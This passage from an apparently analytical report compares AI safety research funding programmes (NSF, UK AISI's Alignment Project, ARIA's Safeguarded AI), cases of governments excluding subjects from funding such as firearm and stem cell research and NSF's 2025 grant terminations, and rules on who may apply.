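| Virginia | Stress tests for driving software | Vehicles |
| Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Methods for assessing safety in uncertain surroundings | Autonomous systems |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Safety during rare events | Power systems |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error | Reinforcement learning |
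| Pennsylvania | Trial-and-error learning with precise safety constraints | Reinforcement learning, with robotics |
| Harvard | Theoretical assurances for systems such as ChatGPT | Generative models |
| UCLA, Illinois | Checking and enforcing safety constraints on generated output | Generative models |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the data used in training | Machine learning in general |

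Eight of the 11 awards concern autonomous systems, power systems or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Two explicitly concern generative models. A few of these classifications rely on the universities' fuller descriptions. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes the project there as a learning architecture for autonomous systems, and Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* gives collisions with vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as its example. The joint Pennsylvania and Berkeley project could have been classified as general machine learning, since the researchers want their methods to work widely, but they planned to test them on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise.

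Georgia Tech won a $400,000 award that is not among these 11, so it probably comes from the second round. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* describes a framework that combines control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods (techniques for proving that a system meets a specification). The work belongs with the autonomous systems in the table. One award is too few to show whether the second round followed the same pattern.

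### Whether the wording caused the pattern

NSF required a kind of guarantee that suits systems with a measurable state and a limited set of surroundings, such as robots. That may be why it funded work on robots, but several other explanations fit the same 11 awards.

NSF's text allowed a wider range of research than the awards might suggest. Officials wrote that safety might depend on new ways to examine how a trained model works inside, which describes interpretability research. They also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a familiar concern in alignment research, among the behaviours that developers should prevent. Yet none of NSF's 11 summaries describes a project that inspects a model's internal logic. This may be partly because NSF invited such work only "in some instances", while it required a safety property and a validation plan from every applicant.

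Researchers could also interpret the requirements quite freely. Nikolai Matni, who leads the joint Pennsylvania and Berkeley project, says in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) that some people would take "end-to-end" to mean a guarantee on a whole system rather than its parts. His team took it to mean the whole process from design to deployment, so that when a robot slips on a patch of oil, the data is used to design the next version. The team still won a grant, and if NSF accepted that reading, a language-model team could presumably have found a workable one too.

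The programme's origins may explain both the wording and the awards. In February 2025, the programme's grantees met other AI safety researchers at a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Durrett and colleagues (2025) write that the need for safe autonomous control and robotics prompted the programme. They add that safety is just as important for chatbots and medical advice but "less well-defined". They list Anindya Banerjee, one of the programme's four directors at NSF, as a participant, so the account probably reflects some inside knowledge. If the programme grew out of robotics and control, researchers in those fields would have been the first to hear about it and the most likely to recognise their own work in it, whatever the exact wording.

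The timing also favoured control theorists, who could draw on years of results about keeping machines within safe limits. NSF posted the call only three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few academics had spent long on chatbot safety. Those who wanted to start had three months to write a proposal.

The proposals that NSF declined would help distinguish between these explanations. If a third of them concerned generative models, reviewers or the criteria must have worked against such projects. If hardly any did, few researchers in that area knew about the call or thought it worth answering. NSF treats reviews as confidential, but it let Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures see the proposals and unattributed reviews, so all three organisations could make this comparison. They could not, however, count the language-model researchers who read the requirements and decided not to apply.

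The wording probably influenced how researchers approached a problem more than which system they studied. Both generative AI projects offer the kind of assurances NSF wanted. The Harvard team promised mathematically rigorous methods, and the UCLA and Illinois team set out to verify and enforce constraints. A project that only catalogued ways chatbots mislead people would have had trouble with the required safety plan.

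Some of the influence was only on wording. The Georgia Tech project's abstract, as given in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a whole sentence from NSF's call about the limits of testing on fixed data, with "high-stakes" changed to "complex". The researchers may well have agreed with the sentence, but a keyword count of abstracts would partly count NSF's own wording.

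### The Alignment Project's two questions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) took a more open approach in the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* poses two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if the systems attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Researchers call the first problem AI control and the second alignment. Neither question requires applicants to use a particular method, or even a mathematical style of argument.

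The institute also published a long list of suggested problems. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides them into 11 areas, from the most theoretical to the most practical:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
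- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a trained model and drawing out what it can do)
- AI control

Many of these are existing academic disciplines, and the institute chose them partly to attract people who had never worked on alignment. It advised readers to go straight to their own field rather than read the whole agenda. A game theorist could therefore find a problem in familiar terms without learning how language models work. This is a mild form of specification, in which the funder supplies the questions but words them for several audiences.

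Officials presented the list as a guide, welcomed projects outside it, and pointed applicants to lists by others, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), they told applicants that they had no preference between theory and experiment and would accept policy research that fitted the priorities. Projects on software security or data privacy could qualify if the applicant linked them to AI safety and security risks. A team studying attacks on AI systems, whose work NSF would have turned away in 2023, could therefore argue that its work qualified.

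The list may have mattered more in practice than this suggests. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had to choose on the form the priority area that best described their proposal. The assessors' relevance test also favoured proposals that matched the priorities in particular. Someone with an idea outside all 11 areas could still apply, but would have had to pick an area that didn't fit and then persuade an assessor who had the list to hand.

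The level of detail also varied between areas. On the forum LessWrong, UK AISI explained that many of the alignment questions dealt with scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and collaborators had concentrated on them. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. In debate, one such method, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The institute reasonably warned readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance, but a newcomer with six weeks to apply would still find it easier to answer a well-developed question than to invent one.

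The 60 funded projects span fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, according to the AI Security Institute, which describes three of them in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its designers want the checking component to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, how to influence an AI system's behaviour by controlling what it remembers. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns.

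Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a group that includes Van Roy and will study what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences.

These five projects fit the agenda closely. Bergemann and Morris's project belongs under economic theory, for example, and Van Roy's model could go under learning theory or probabilistic methods. None of the five centres on a robot, a vehicle or a power grid. But they are not a random sample, because the institute picked three to show the programme's range and Stanford publicised two involving its own staff. We can't tell from them how many of the 60 winners came from outside the 11 areas, or whether debate and oversight received more than their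 share.

The scope text is only one of many differences between the programmes that could explain the striking contrast with NSF's awards. The Alignment Project opened more than two years later, when far more academics were using language models. It accepted applications from companies as well as universities and nonprofits, anywhere in the world. It was also publicly launched as an alignment programme, whereas NSF's programme had its roots in autonomous machines. A fairer test would offer the same researchers two calls at the same time, as the Air Force did with small firms. No AI safety funder is known to have run such a test.

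### One programme director's thesis

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research, gives a single director much of the power to set a programme's scope. The director writes a thesis about what technology should exist, and ARIA pays teams to build the parts. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with a thesis by David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad.

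Dalrymple wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees of safety. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described as an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. One set of teams would create languages and software for describing the world mathematically and checking proofs. A second would train AI models to use these tools. A third would try out the results in real settings, such as energy networks or supply chains.

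This scope was much narrower than NSF's or the Alignment Project's, since applicants had to accept Dalrymple's route to safety as well as the goal. There is a good case for a narrow scope when the parts have to fit together, because an open call would be unlikely to produce a modelling language, a proof checker and a trained model that worked with one another. But a narrow scope can also let one person's forecast determine what a whole group of researchers may propose.

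The forecast soon needed revising. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. ARIA was about to choose a team for the main machine-learning work, but Dalrymple thought it would more likely than not have selected nobody, because companies would soon develop many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once, and ARIA did so shortly before applications closed.

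Dalrymple's reason was essentially additionality, meaning that public money adds little if it pays for something private laboratories are about to produce. The decision looks sensible on those grounds, and the quick cancellation saved assessors from judging proposals that ARIA no longer wanted. It was worse for applicants, some of whom had presumably spent weeks on proposals for a competition that ARIA cancelled just before the deadline.

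ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for this work, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a second call, for applications in systems that combine software with physical equipment. Teams with first-phase grants could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extensions for a few. One first-phase team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA cancelled the next round of funding planned for teams like this, even though nobody had found fault with their work.

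Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director and published a new thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she explains that the programme changed direction because AI had advanced faster than the first thesis assumed, and because governments now seemed less likely to agree in time that powerful systems should operate only behind a gatekeeper. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software and control systems with proofs that they work as specified.

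| | Original plan (2024) | Revised plan (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that gatekeepers can make powerful AI safe to use | Use AI to build and verify secure, reliable systems |
| Machine learning | A dedicated team to train specialised models | No dedicated team; companies' models will use the tools |
| Mathematical tools | Mainly for controlling physical systems | A broader toolkit, also for software, hardware and scientific models |
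| First applications | Physical systems such as energy networks and supply chains | Cybersecurity |

The new thesis made some research easier to fund. For instance, Ammann wants social scientists to study how groups should decide what level of risk is acceptable, and how institutions can remain accountable when they rely on verified AI systems. But that part of the programme had already allocated its money when the thesis appeared, so the description was little help to anyone still looking for a grant.

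The remaining money was for applications. In a call that closed on 1 July 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme offered one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation. An engineer who could prove that an AI controller would keep a power grid stable suited the programme well in 2024, but by 2026 would have needed to show that the grid's software could withstand an attack.

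## Excluding subjects from funding

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call excluded work on attacks against AI systems, but researchers who studied such attacks could still apply to NSF's cybersecurity programmes. When an agency stops funding a subject altogether, researchers have to find another funder or change subject.

Governments exclude a subject from funding in at least three ways. They can ban funding for it by law, pass a vaguer restriction that officials and researchers then treat as a ban, or end grants they have already made. Congress came close to a fourth with the Coburn amendment of 2013, which let NSF fund political science only if it served national security or the economy.

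Suppose a computer scientist wants to find out whether a company's hiring software rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A ban on research into algorithmic discrimination would stop the project before it started, but the rule would at least be clear. A rule against "promoting" hiring quotas would leave the study legal, though a cautious university lawyer might still advise against it. If the agency ended the grant in its second year, the scientist could lose the money after collecting the data but before analysing it.

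### Firearm research after 1996

In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the federal spending bill with the support of the National Rifle Association. It barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its funds "to advocate or promote gun control". *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (Betz, Ranney and Wintemute, 2016) points out that this did not prohibit research. But Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount it had spent on firearm injury research, and most people took this as a signal to avoid the subject.

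A CDC official who approved a study of gun storage and child deaths risked an angry hearing if the results favoured a storage law, while nobody in Congress was likely to complain about a study the CDC had turned down. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the NIH. Dickey later regretted the result. In an open letter in December 2015, he wrote that he had meant to keep federal money out of political advocacy and that research could have continued without infringing gun owners' rights.

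In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) measured papers about gun violence in the United States as a share of all papers in the clinical, life and social sciences. They used a statistical method for finding the years in which a trend changes.

| Period | Yearly change in gun violence papers as a share of all papers |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Up 17.8% |
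| 1996–2002 | No significant change |
| 2002–2011 | Down 8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | Up 20.4% |

Over the nine years from 2002, the share fell by slightly more than half. It then more than tripled by 2018.

The share stopped growing in the year of the amendment, which suggests a link, but it did not start falling until six years later. Existing grants and publication delays could explain some of that lag, though six years is a long time. The share fell more steeply in the social sciences than in the life sciences, even though the restriction was aimed at a health agency. Violent crime had also dropped sharply since the early 1990s, which may have made the subject less attractive to researchers. Chien and colleagues had no comparison subject to help separate these causes, and they attribute the decline only partly to federal funding.

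In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, Stark and Shah (2017) estimated how much federal research money each of 30 leading causes of death would receive if funding followed the number of deaths. On that basis, gun violence would have received about $1.4 billion between 2004 and 2015. It received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of that amount. The number of papers published on gun violence was 4.5 per cent of the number predicted from deaths.

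Dickey's amendment can't explain all of the gap, because falls received even less money relative to deaths than gun violence did, and Congress had never discouraged anyone from studying falls. Part of the shortfall probably comes from a general neglect of injuries compared with diseases. Deaths are also a crude guide to how much research a subject needs, since funders have to consider whether more research would help.

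Federal money came back in stages. After the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the health agencies in January 2013 that they could study the causes of gun violence. By early 2016 the NIH had funded three studies explicitly about firearm injury, according to Betz and colleagues, while Congress continued to block extra money for the CDC. Congress did not give the two agencies dedicated funding until fiscal year 2020, when it provided $25 million but left the Dickey Amendment in place.

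The recovery in publications had begun around 2011, before any of this. Foundations had paid for some of the work in the meantime, and mass shootings had made the subject more prominent. Federal money seems very unlikely to have started the recovery, though it may well have sustained it.

### Losing the people who train researchers

A field that loses its grants also loses students, because a doctoral student needs a supervisor who knows the subject and can pay for several years of work. With fewer students, the field later has fewer supervisors. Two decades after the amendment, Betz and colleagues wrote that only a handful of experienced investigators were still active in firearm violence research and that the lack of money had "dried up the pipeline" of new ones.

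Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, sorted firearm researchers into generations by the senior author of their first firearm paper. First-generation authors published that paper without an established firearm researcher as senior author. Second-generation authors had a first-generation senior author, and so on. By November 2023, Wiebe had found 91 first-generation authors but only 24 in the third generation. Only 35 per cent of second-generation authors had brought anyone else into the field.

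Most of the third generation had appeared in the previous five years, nearly half a century after the first paper in the tree. That fits the idea that a field rebuilds slowly, because funders can recruit an established scientist within months, but an experienced supervisor takes perhaps ten years to develop.

The tree is weaker evidence that the funding restriction caused the damage. Wiebe, a firearm researcher, started from prominent authors he already knew and worked outwards through their co-authors. He did not draw a tree for a field that had kept its funding, so 35 per cent could be normal. Some second-generation authors are also too new to have trained anyone. By Wiebe's count, the field gained 17 first-generation authors in the 1990s and 17 in the 2000s, so outsiders kept entering at the same rate when funding was scarce. The number rose to 31 in the 2010s.

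### Stem cells after 2001

The restrictions on embryonic stem cells were much clearer. Since 1996 Congress had banned federal spending on research that destroys human embryos, in another amendment that Dickey helped to write. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed on that date, so a laboratory could tell whether a line qualified by checking its date of origin. Privately funded research could continue as before.

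*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the effect of Bush's policy on American science by comparing stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields grew quickly after breakthroughs in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research. The economists counted later papers that cited the founding work in each field, and compared those by American scientists with those by scientists elsewhere. If American stem cell research fell behind while American work on RNA interference did not, the policy was the likely cause.

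The United States produced 35 to 40 per cent less stem cell research than this comparison predicted. The number of papers could still have risen each year, because the shortfall is measured against expected output rather than earlier output. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which American scientists began to catch up.

Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery. Elite universities probably did well because they had private money. Harvard, for example, used private funds to create new cell lines and gave them to other laboratories. In 2004, California's voters also approved $3 billion in bonds for stem cell research. Partners in countries with looser rules offered another route, but biologists at less wealthy universities who had no contacts abroad had neither option.

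The study by Furman, Murray and Stern is better evidence than the firearm studies because it had a comparison field. It also concerns a milder restriction, which had a clear boundary and left some federal money available. So a two-year dip and then a partial recovery may be close to the best outcome a field can expect when a government limits its funding.

### NSF's priorities of April 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a statement of priorities that affected AI ethics research. Under the statement and accompanying guidance (NSF 2025), the agency would not support research aimed at combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' right to free speech. It also gave low priority to projects that benefited only groups defined by protected characteristics such as race or sex.

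Both rules came with qualifications. NSF said researchers could still study people by protected characteristics if this was intrinsic to the question, filled an important gap in knowledge and was not about widening participation in science. It gave technology for people with disabilities as an example. A study of why a skin cancer detector misses more tumours on dark skin should therefore be eligible, since skin colour is part of the technical problem. It is less clear whether an audit of a lending algorithm for unfair treatment of Black applicants would be eligible, because an official could consider the benefit too narrow even if the researcher argued that race was intrinsic to the question.

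The misinformation rule was just as unclear. A program that flags fabricated videos might help a voter, a bank or a newspaper. A social media company could also use it to remove posts, and an official might decide that the project therefore threatened free speech.

NSF told applicants that there was no list of words to avoid, but applicants had good reason to try to guess which words were risky. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit recorded that NSF had picked out grants to end "through keyword searches and analytics", and thought the results strongly suggested that the searches had targeted words such as "equity" and "justice". Several agencies have since admitted using keywords to screen grants at the University of California, according to Zinshteyn's *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions worth of California* (2026).

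New proposals could fail on the same grounds. NSF began using its procedure for returning proposals without review on those that did not match its priorities. It had normally used the procedure for problems such as missing sections. Officials could now use it at any point before the final decision, so some proposals came back with expert reviews attached. Even a proposal that reviewers favored could therefore be officially classed as not having completed review.

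### How many grants NSF ended

The terminations began on the day of the statement. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, had been at NSF since 14 April, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. NSF told grantees it would not consider appeals.

Estimates of the scale of the grant terminations differ because they cover different dates and value the grants differently. DOGE and Nextgov/FCW counted the first wave. NSF later posted its own list, which COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* summarises for social scientists. Grant Witness, a public database of disrupted grants run by volunteers, tracks the money that researchers had not yet spent. *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (Physics Today) reports its total for August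 2025, and *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) gives a newer one.

| Source and date | Grants | Value | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE, April 2025 | 402 | $233 million | Savings claimed by DOGE |
| Nextgov/FCW, April 2025 | About 430 | $328 million | Grants on a spreadsheet the outlet obtained |
| NSF's list, 21 May 2025 (COSSA) | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | All grants ended by that date, apparently including money already spent |
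| Grant Witness, 29 August 2025 (Physics Today) | 1,552 | About $860 million | Unspent money; leaves out 417 grants that NSF had possibly reinstated |
| Grant Witness, June 2026 (Scott) | Not stated | $762 million | Unspent money in grants still terminated, as of the day each was first disrupted |

Grant Witness changed how it calculates unspent money, so the drop of about $100 million between the last two rows does not mean that researchers recovered that much.

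NSF ended some of these grants for reasons other than their subject. Nearly 200 belonged to Harvard and were part of a wider cancellation of that university's funding, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). Of the 1,752 grants on NSF's list, 839 came from its education directorate and accounted for $888 million, so most of the money had been for teaching and training. The social sciences lost 320 grants worth $91 million.

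NSF has continued to disrupt grants on a smaller scale. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had no foreign funding. Ross (2026), who helps run Grant Witness and openly opposes the cuts, suspects in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that the agency was retaliating for the university's success in court. A judge had already made NSF restore two of the 18 grants. The grants' topics varied widely, so a search for forbidden subjects would not explain why NSF chose them. NSF had not updated its own list since June 2025, so later cases are hard to count.

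### AI projects among the cancelled grants

AI ethics projects made up a small part of the total, but several can be identified. Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, reports that the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant to design a tool for detecting AI-fabricated videos and photos. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs, targeting bird feeder research* mentions a computer scientist who had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others who wanted to help people recognise deepfakes.

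Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. NSF gave no official explanation. Fiesler, who had three NSF grants, told Miller and Zimmer (2025), "This is the one that I thought was totally safe." If a specialist in technology ethics could not tell which of her own grants was in danger, a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would have little chance of predicting which subjects might lose funding.

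Some of the cancelled work was closer to technical safety. Nextgov/FCW's spreadsheet included projects on protecting cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled systems such as vehicles and power grids. Several of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards also concerned such systems, but none of those awards is among the cancellations these outlets describe.

The press accounts were published within weeks of the cancellations and do not cover what happened to the projects afterwards. The court orders that restored other grants covered researchers at the University of California, so the Rochester and Colorado projects would have needed another way to continue. A university or foundation could have paid for the work. The research might also have continued more slowly without pay, as happened with a physics teaching network whose organisers volunteered to keep its online meetings going.

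### What the courts have decided

In June 2025, University of California researchers sued to recover their grants. Later that month Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, and NSF reinstated 114 awards at 45 institutions. Although the case was about one university, the awards were spread across many institutions, presumably because its researchers share projects with colleagues elsewhere.

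The researchers mainly argued that agencies had punished them for their views on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and had acted arbitrarily by sending form letters that gave no reason specific to the grant.

On 26 May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the injunction on the free speech argument and reversed it on the form-letter argument. It treated the form-letter complaint as essentially a contract dispute, which belongs in a different court that generally can't order an agency to reinstate a grant. On free speech, the judges said that a government may close a programme, but that searching an open programme for people with unwelcome opinions probably violates the First Amendment, even when researchers have to compete for the money.

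The agencies have since made their position harder to defend. In July 2026, NSF and four other agencies admitted choosing grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", according to Farella's *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a running history by one of the plaintiffs' law firms. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal. No justice publicly dissented, and the lawsuit continues (ABC News, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026). The Court's refusal left the injunction in place but did not settle the constitutional question for the rest of the country.

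In September 2025 another judge refused to grant a preliminary injunction to a coalition of scientists' organisations that had challenged the loss of more than 1,600 NSF grants (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*).

Work on deepfakes may also have weaker protection than work on algorithmic bias, even at the University of California. The free speech ruling covers grants that agencies ended under two presidential orders on DEI, and the judges reasoned that DEI is a viewpoint rather than a neutral topic. NSF based its misinformation rule on a separate order about censorship, so a researcher who builds a deepfake detector would have to show that this work also expresses a viewpoint, which seems harder to argue. NSF did promise not to end again the grants it had ended by form letter, but only while the Supreme Court proceedings lasted.

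The ruling does not help much with future calls. The plaintiffs did not challenge the scope of any programme, and the judges accepted that a government can decide which activities to pay for. NSF could probably close a programme on AI fairness, or leave fairness out of the next call, with little legal risk, so researchers on bias have more protection for existing grants than for pending proposals.

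### The argument over the rule

The government's best argument appeals to democratic choice. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the Department of Justice says that research agencies have broad criteria and far more applicants than they can fund, so they must decide which aims to support. NSF funds roughly one proposal in five. New presidents change those aims, and President Biden's administration favoured grants that advanced racial equity. On this view, voters who elected a president opposed to DEI should not have to keep paying for DEI grants just because an earlier administration signed them.

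Excluding subjects from funding can be reasonable. A public funder needs preferences to choose between a telescope and a deepfake detector. Few people would object if a government stopped funding research into better cigarettes, and the AI Security Institute's supporters seldom complain that it prefers some subjects to others.

The argument is much weaker for a grant that is half finished. Reviewers have already judged it, staff have taken jobs, and the public has paid for data that nobody may now analyse. Zhang (2025) reports in *Researchers Scramble Following NSF Grant Cuts* that Vashti Sawtelle of Michigan State University had 11 people lose paid positions when NSF ended one grant. A government that wanted new priorities could have let old grants run out and changed the next calls for proposals. This would have taken a few years longer but wasted less.

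The case against misinformation research also lacks evidence. Officials said the research had led to the censorship of conservatives online, but Myers found no evidence that any of the studies had done so, and none of the grant abstracts that the New York Times reviewed called for censoring anything. NSF also ended a grant to Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer who studied ways to get around censorship in China. Wustrow suspected that someone had seen the word "censorship" and misunderstood it. A rule against funding censorship tools would be easy to defend, but it would not have excluded his work.

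Keyword searches make such mistakes likely. Portland State University lost an internship programme called "Diverse Internships in Semiconductor Careers", although its recruiting flyer did not target any group and the administration wants more chips made in America. The problem could be worse in AI research, because "bias", "fairness" and "discrimination" all have technical meanings. An engineer may write about the bias of an estimator, for example, in a paper that has nothing to do with social justice.

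### What this means for AI ethics research

The firearm case suggests that any damage will be slow to appear in publication counts. Gun violence papers kept their share for six years after 1996, and papers on algorithmic bias published in 2026 mostly draw on money and data from earlier years. A high number of AI ethics papers next year would therefore be poor evidence that the terminations did no harm. The number of doctoral students starting in the field would be a better early sign.

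Researchers are also likely to avoid more than the rule forbids. The Dickey Amendment allowed research on guns, and NSF's guidance allows some research on race and sex. But Andrea Goforth, who co-led the Portland State programme, told Zhang that "everyone feels like their grant could be pulled any minute." People who fear losing their grants tend to avoid even permitted topics if they are close to forbidden ones, and a court victory for one university may not reassure them.

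AI ethics researchers can avoid some exclusions by relabelling their projects. Firearm researchers lacked this option because it is difficult to study gun deaths without mentioning guns. But a project on whether a medical model works equally well for women and men could become a project on "reliability across patient populations" with few changes to the experiments. Relabelling would protect some technical work and make the field look smaller than it is. It would do little for a sociologist who studies how welfare algorithms affect poor Black families, since the social question is the whole project.

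If the stem cell pattern holds, wealthy universities will recover first. The obvious sources of replacement money all have drawbacks. The largest philanthropic sums in AI safety are for technical work, and the UK AI Security Institute no longer focuses on bias. Researchers who audit AI companies' products may not want to depend on those companies for money. Another public agency may favour different questions, as Lin and colleagues found when they compared suicide research under health and justice funders.

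The earlier cases don't provide a usable estimate of how much AI ethics research will disappear. Stem cell scientists faced one stable rule with a fixed cutoff date, and firearm researchers waited more than 20 years for Congress to provide dedicated money. NSF's rule rests on presidential orders, which a new president could revoke in January 2029. By then, a student who started a doctorate in autumn 2025 would probably be more than halfway through it, working on a subject that had seemed safe from exclusion when they chose it.

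## Deciding who may apply

Researchers whose subject qualifies for funding can still be ineligible because of where they work, where they live or how many proposals they have already submitted.

Four hypothetical applicants want public funding for AI safety work, each from the country where they are based. The first is a professor with a permanent university post. The second is a doctoral student who lives on a stipend and has an idea for detecting when a language model is lying. The third is an unaffiliated researcher who left a software company last year and works from home. The fourth is a two-year-old nonprofit whose six staff test whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack.

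### What the tests protect

Most public funders pay organisations rather than people. An organisation has accounts an auditor can inspect, and it can replace a researcher who falls ill. NSF's *Pre-Submission Information*, part of the agency's 2023 rulebook, gives accountability as the reason for refusing direct funding to unaffiliated people, since anyone who receives federal money must be able to follow the government's rules on costs and audits. A later edition of the rulebook still lists unaffiliated people as ineligible.

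Requiring the host institution to employ the lead researcher makes the institution answerable for that person and improves the chance that somebody will finish the work. Restricting funding to organisations in the funder's own country keeps jobs and skills there, and a government can recover misspent money more easily from an organisation under its own courts' jurisdiction. Some funders reserve money for early-career scientists so that the field will have a next generation of researchers. Funders limit the number of applications to keep the reviewers' workload manageable.

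To avoid conflicts of interest, NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, its partners in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, from taking part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

### Four applicants, four programmes

Two British schemes are useful comparisons for the NSF programme and the Alignment Project. The first is the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the AI Security Institute's first grant scheme, announced in May 2024 when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The scheme offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI, and the institute selected 20 projects. The second is an ordinary grant from one of UKRI's research councils, which fund most academic subjects.

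| Could they lead a project? | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Ordinary UK research council grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doctoral student | In practice, no | Only if the university employs them | Only if an eligible host employs them | Very unlikely without a job contract |
| Unaffiliated researcher | No | Possibly, through a host organisation | No | Only with a formal position at an eligible organisation |
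| Two-year-old nonprofit | Yes, if it counts as a research organisation | Yes, if registered and financially sound | Yes, if its research environment is good enough | Probably only in calls open to charities and similar bodies |

The professor is eligible everywhere, since universities and research agencies developed these rules together over decades. The other three run into different problems.

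In the NSF programme, universities applied "on behalf of their faculty members", and NSF advises graduate students to become research assistants to faculty instead of submitting proposals. The UK research councils do not require applicants to have a PhD, according to UKRI's *Individual eligibility*. But a project lead must have either an employment contract that lasts at least until the grant ends or a "substantial relationship" with an eligible organisation, such as an emeritus or honorary position, that lets them work as an employee would. Being enrolled as a student probably does not meet this requirement.

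The nonprofit may be too young to qualify. To apply for any research council call, an organisation must be based and owned in the UK, run not for profit, and have a record of earlier research funding or impact. It must also prove that it is financially viable. UKRI's *Organisational eligibility* suggests three years of audited accounts as evidence, which a two-year-old organisation can't have. The accounts are only an example, so UKRI might accept other evidence, but the nonprofit would be relying on an official's goodwill.

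Some UKRI calls offer charities and social enterprises a second route, in which they apply first and go through checks only if they win. The checks are lighter for grants of up to £20,000 or £200,000 than for larger ones. This route suits a new organisation much better, provided that UKRI has opened a suitable call.

UKRI (2021) required independent research organisations to have averaged at least £500,000 a year in research income over the previous three years, and to have a strong record of benefiting the British economy and society. The criteria UKRI published in August 2026 set no minimum income.

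NSF and the two AI Security Institute schemes set no minimum age for a nonprofit. The Alignment Project required only that a nonprofit be a registered legal entity run for a collective, public or social benefit, and that it pass financial checks. LawZero won funding even though it had launched publicly only three months before the first deadline. But its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the most cited scientists alive, so its success is weak evidence of how six unknown evaluators would fare when reviewers looked at their track record.

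### The Alignment Project's employment rule

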